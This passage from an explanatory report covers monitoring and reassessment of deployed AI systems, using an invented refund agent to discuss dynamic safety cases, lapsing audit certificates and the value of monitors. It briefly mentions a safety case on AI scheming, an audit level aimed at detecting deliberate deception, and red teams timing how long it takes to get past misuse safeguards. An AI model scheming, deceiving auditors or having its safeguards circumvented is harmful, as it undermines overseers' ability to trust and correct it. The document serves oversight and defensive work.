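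| OMB M-25-21 | Testing and impact assessment | Monitoring and periodic human review | Agency's own reassessment schedule | In force for high-impact federal uses |

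## How can assessments and monitoring be combined?

Most of these rules require both an assessment before use and monitoring afterwards, but they give little detail on which measurements should trigger which retests. In several proposed designs, the assessment records a claim and the assumptions behind it, monitoring checks whether those assumptions still hold, and someone retests the claim if one fails.

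The invented retailer claims that its agent wrongly pays at most 0.5% of refund requests. The claim depends, among other things, on the supplier still running the tested model and on couriers marking delivered parcels as "delivered". The retailer can check both assumptions every day, but it may need three weeks to learn whether a particular refund was correct.

A claim can still be true when one of its assumptions fails. The agent might have understood the courier's new wording, but the March tests can't show that it did. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) therefore describes monitors that can reinforce, weaken or reopen a claim. Its safety argument also records what each claim depends on, so engineers can recheck only the claims in doubt. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, calls the general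 pattern "continuous recertification".

The retailer still has to measure the failure rate directly, because nobody can list every assumption. If fraudsters found a trick that no one had imagined in March, the claim could be false even if every listed assumption held.

### Safety cases with live indicators

A safety case, such as Google DeepMind's on scheming, is usually a document that its authors finish before release. A dynamic safety case stays connected to the running system. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) traces the idea to Denney and colleagues in 2015. The connection is often a safety performance indicator, a term from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. Each indicator is a metric with a threshold, tied to one claim in the safety argument. If the metric crosses the threshold, the system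 has violated the claim.

Lagging indicators count failures that have already happened, such as accidents. Leading indicators give earlier warning, for example by counting how often a system interprets its inputs with low confidence. For the refund agent, confirmed wrongful payments would be a lagging indicator, and unfamiliar courier statuses would be a leading indicator.

Herd and Heinemann built a dynamic safety case for software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before release, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.7%. During operation, a monitor records a violation whenever the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones in a video frame. After every ten frames, it converts the number of good frames, r, and violations, s, into three figures that add up to 1:

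belief = r/(r + s + 2)

disbelief = s/(r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

Ten good frames give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. Seven good frames and three violations give a belief of 0.58 and a disbelief of 0.25. The method then merges these figures with the existing confidence in the claim. Good frames raise that confidence gradually, while violations immediately turn some of the belief into disbelief.

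This asymmetry makes sense for safety, but the resulting score is not a probability of failure, because Herd and Heinemann deliberately depart from the usual statistical rules for updating. They also tested the method only in a driving simulator, which has a list of every cone's position. A real car has no such list, just as the retailer has no immediate record of which refunds were wrong. They suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists, so that a noisy indicator doesn't keep switching a response on and off, but this adds to the detection delay.

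*CUBICS* (2026) notes that most monitors typically report whether the system has violated a constraint, without estimating how likely a failure has become. That would often be enough for the retailer, since a reported violation can prompt a retest, which then estimates how likely a failure is. The argument also doesn't need to be connected to operating data in full. In *ACCESS* (2024), a method for engineering safety-critical systems, practitioners choose which parts to connect. The automated check reports whether the argument still holds but never takes control of the system.

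AI developers also need a way to handle updates. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for the claim that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The template calls for a controlled process for updates and rollbacks, live indicators within preset limits, and a comparison showing no statistically significant decline from the previous version.

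That comparison is weak evidence if the test is small. Suppose an old version failed in 1 of 200 cases and a new one fails in 4 of 200. The observed failure rate has quadrupled, but the difference is not statistically significant. The retailer would do better to require that the upper bound on the new version's failure rate stay below the retailer's limit. In another template, Lee and colleagues use a stricter rule of this kind that requires any decline to stay within a stated margin at a stated level of confidence.

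They also describe why dynamic safety cases are hard to run at scale. Live data can produce more evidence than anyone can process, software cannot easily revise an argument when a system's behaviour changes, and the field lacks common standards and tools.

### Certificates that lapse

Developers usually write their own safety cases. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors verify developers' safety claims and issue certificates that stay valid only while their conditions are met. Each certificate would specify the model version, safety settings and deployment route it covers, and which changes count as material. After a material change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone reviewed the change.

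Auditors would check each part of a company about as often as that part changes. They would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happen. Automated checks would continuously monitor what changes quickly, such as settings and API behaviour.

The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, a small team spends a few weeks on an audit and relies heavily on what the company says. At the second, auditors spend months gathering their own evidence and verify that the company has deployed the model they examined. Abraham and Bucknall found that outsiders cannot verify this at any of nine providers. The third level gives auditors continuous access for several years and is the first to include certificates that downgrade automatically. The fourth is meant to detect deliberate deception.

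Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for leading developers. In January 2026, they judged the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible, so live certification was still a plan. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and would benefit from more demand for audits, though the group also wants an oversight body to discipline poor auditors.

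Cost is one objection to these audits. A first-level audit would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, though these estimates are very uncertain. Even at $300,000, a first-level audit would cost the invented retailer as much as 15 of its own $20,000 assessments. The retailer would have to rely on its supplier's certificate for the model and test its own prompts and tools.

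The problem of access is harder to solve with money. Auditors may need model weights, internal logs and interviews with staff, and the information that would reassure outsiders is often what a thief or competitor would want. Companies could divide this information among several auditors, or let auditors work inside the company, as regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants. Cryptography may eventually let a company prove a fact about its system without revealing anything else. So far, evaluations that protect the company's and the auditor's secrets in this way have worked only on small systems that were not in production.

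There is also no consensus on which changes are material. If the threshold is too low, a product like Cursor's Composer, which gets a new version about every five hours, could lose its certificate with each one. If the threshold is too high, an edit as small as the one that changed Grok's behaviour won't count as material.

If suspected changes occurred at the average rate that Chauvin and colleagues found, the hypothetical retailer could afford a full retest after each one, at a total cost of about $17,000 a year. A developer that changes its service every day would need a cheaper first step, such as a short automated test to determine whether a full review is necessary.

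### Which evidence should lead for which risk

How far an operator can rely on monitoring depends on how often the harm occurs, whether the operator can observe it and whether anyone can undo it. Wrongful refunds happen often enough for the retailer's staff to count them. If staff review 500 random conversations in a week and find no wrongful refunds, that result is more than 50 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.2% as at 1%.

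For help towards a biological weapon, however, even a perfect record of incidents would provide almost no evidence about whether the risk was acceptable. A year without an attack is only 1.01 times as likely if the yearly chance of one is 0.01% as if it is 1%. The developer also sees only the conversation, not what the user does afterwards, and nobody can reverse an attack. Jackson and colleagues add that catastrophic AI risks have little empirical precedent, and that experts dispute the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers in them.

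For such risks, tests before release have to lead, but monitoring still matters. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, imagine a developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. A red team measures how long it takes to get past the safeguards, and the developer uses the result to estimate the risk. It then follows three policies:

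- It does not release a model whose estimated risk is above a set threshold.
- After release, the red team keeps looking for weaknesses, including methods that appear on social media and black markets.
- The developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access before the estimated risk crosses the threshold.

Under the third policy, a developer that needs a month to respond has to estimate the risk a month from now, allowing for the possibility that its safeguards suddenly stop working. Clymer and colleagues call the month an arbitrary stand-in for the developer's real response time. The developer monitors the strength of its safeguards because it can't wait for attacks to happen and count them. Its estimate is reliable only if the red team is at least as capable as the novices it represents.

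The table applies the same reasoning to some of the invented agent's other risks.

| Harm | How often | Can the operator observe it? | Can anyone undo it? | Evidence that should lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refund | Several a day at the limit | Yes, often weeks later | Until the bank pays overnight | Random review of real refunds |
| Worse treatment of Spanish speakers | Constantly, in small amounts | Only across thousands of cases | Partly | Long-term comparison of large groups |
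| Leak of a customer's address | Once in 100,000 requests | Sometimes | No | Tests before release and a check that blocks the reply |
| Help towards a biological weapon | No usable record | Rarely | No | Tests of capabilities and safeguards before release |

Srivastava proposes rules that also put consequences ahead of frequency, sorting risks into four monitoring tiers. A severe or irreversible harm always belongs in one of the top two, however good the safeguards are. By default, the top tier requires daily checks of its signals, weekly human reviews and monthly tests of its controls, and permission to operate lasts at most 90 days. The lowest tier requires a monthly check and an annual review. These intervals are illustrative, and nobody has tested whether the rules prevent more harm than simpler ones. But a retailer that divided its effort by frequency alone would devote nearly all of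 it to refunds and almost none to leaked addresses.

### What a monitor is worth

Engineers who maintain bridges can combine periodic inspections with permanent sensors. Kamariotis, Chatzi and Straub (2022), in *A framework for quantifying the value of vibration-based structural health monitoring*, value the sensors by comparing two expected lifetime costs, one with inspections alone and one with inspections and sensors. In both cases, they first find the inspection and repair rules that cost least. They include inspections in both cases because owners almost always inspect their bridges anyway. They also assume that owners would not trust sensors enough to give up inspections.

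The retailer can value a monitor in the same way, using the invented figures from the retest model. A test costs $20,000, a wrong assessment costs $40,000 a month, and a material change happens once every ten months on average. With the best interval of about 3.2 months, scheduled retesting alone costs

√(2 × $20,000 × $40,000 × 0.1) ≈ $12,600 a month

This simple formula overstates the exact cost by about 5%. Now suppose that a monitor catches every material change within a quarter of a month, and that the retailer then pays for a retest. Each change costs $10,000 in losses and $20,000 for the test, which comes to

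0.1 × ($10,000 + $20,000) = $3,000 a month

The retailer no longer needs scheduled tests, so it could pay up to $9,600 a month for this monitor and still come out ahead.

If the monitor catches only half the changes, those cost $1,500 a month. Scheduled tests still have to find the rest, which costs

√(2 × $20,000 × $40,000 × 0.05) ≈ $8,900 a month

The total is $10,400, so the monitor is worth about $2,200 a month. Catching half the changes provides less than a quarter of the full value, mainly because the retailer still has to pay for scheduled tests. A long delay reduces the value further. The table also shows a five-week delay, which was the earlier estimate for a monitor that has to wait for couriers to confirm what happened.

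| Share of changes caught | Monthly value with a delay of a quarter of a month | Monthly value with a delay of five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| All | $9,600 | $6,000 |
| 90% | $5,900 | $2,700 |
| Half | $2,200 | $400 |

These values exclude the cost of running the monitor. At five minutes per conversation, reviewing 500 conversations a week takes about 42 hours, and a full-time clerk would probably cost more than $2,200 a month. On these figures, the weekly review would cost more than it was worth if it caught only half the changes, while a daily count of courier statuses costs almost nothing.

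The estimate also leaves out false alarms. One false alarm a year that led to a full retest would cost about $1,700 a month, which is most of the value of a monitor that catches half the changes. The retailer can avoid much of this cost by looking at a few cases before it orders a retest.

The calculation also assumes that losses build up steadily. A monitor that stopped a shared trick before it cost $200,000 in a day could justify years of spending. But the retailer can't know what share of changes its monitor catches, because it doesn't see the ones the monitor misses. It would be reckless to cancel all scheduled tests on the assumption that the monitor catches every change.

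Monitors can also prevent individual losses, but only if somebody acts in time. Srivastava multiplies the probability of detecting a failure, the probability of intervening in time and the probability that the intervention works. If the retailer's software flagged 80% of wrongful refunds, staff reached half of those before the bank paid, and 95% of cancellations succeeded, the monitor would prevent 38% of the losses. The 38% figure holds only if the failures the monitor misses are as costly as the ones it catches.

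### A one-page plan for the refund agent

Suppose the invented retailer reaches its June review with version 4.4, whose instructions explain the courier's new wording. It runs 598 new cases once each, which avoids the repeated runs that weakened the March result, and the agent makes no wrongful payments. The retailer then writes a plan that begins with the claim:

"Version 4.4, with a refund cap of $200, wrongly pays no more than 0.5% of refund requests, so wrongful refunds cost at most $1,000 a day. The evidence is 598 new cases with no failures. It expires on 17 September. The payments manager is responsible for the responses below."

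| Assumption | Signal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier runs the tested model | Hourly one-token check; supplier's notices | A lasting shift or an announced update | Lower the cap to $20 until the agent passes 598 new cases |
| Instructions and tools match the tested ones | Nightly comparison with the saved settings | Any unapproved difference | Restore the saved settings |
| Courier statuses mean what the agent thinks | Daily count of each status | A new status | Send those claims to staff and check 20 cases |
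| Requests resemble the test cases | Weekly counts by language and type of claim | A group doubles its share | Test new cases from that group |
| The failure rate stays within the limit | Weekly review of 500 random conversations | Cumulative score reaches 5 | Lower the cap to $20, find the cause and retest |
| No trick is spreading | Hourly refund total | Twice the usual amount | Hold that night's payments for review |
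| The payment service enforces the cap | Monthly attempts to exceed it | Any attempt succeeds | Stop automatic refunds |
| Reviewers recognise wrongful refunds | Ten planted mistakes a month | Reviewers find fewer than eight | Retrain them and repeat the review |

*Defeater Cards* (2026) offers a similar format for recording reasons to doubt a safety argument. Each card identifies the claim in doubt, the event that would undermine it, and how somebody would detect and respond to that event.

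A retest takes two days, so several responses limit the damage before the retest is done. With refunds capped at $20 each, the agent could wrongly pay 5% of 1,000 daily requests and lose no more than $1,000 a day. The check for a trick that is spreading works because the bank pays refunds overnight, so staff have until the evening to cancel that day's refunds.

The retailer keeps the three-month review for now. A longer interval would make sense if these signals caught half of all material changes, but the retailer has no evidence yet that they do. It could find out by making harmful changes to a copy of the agent and counting how many set off a trigger.

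The plan covers wrongful refunds only. Each of the agent's other risks, such as leaking a customer's address, needs a page of its own.
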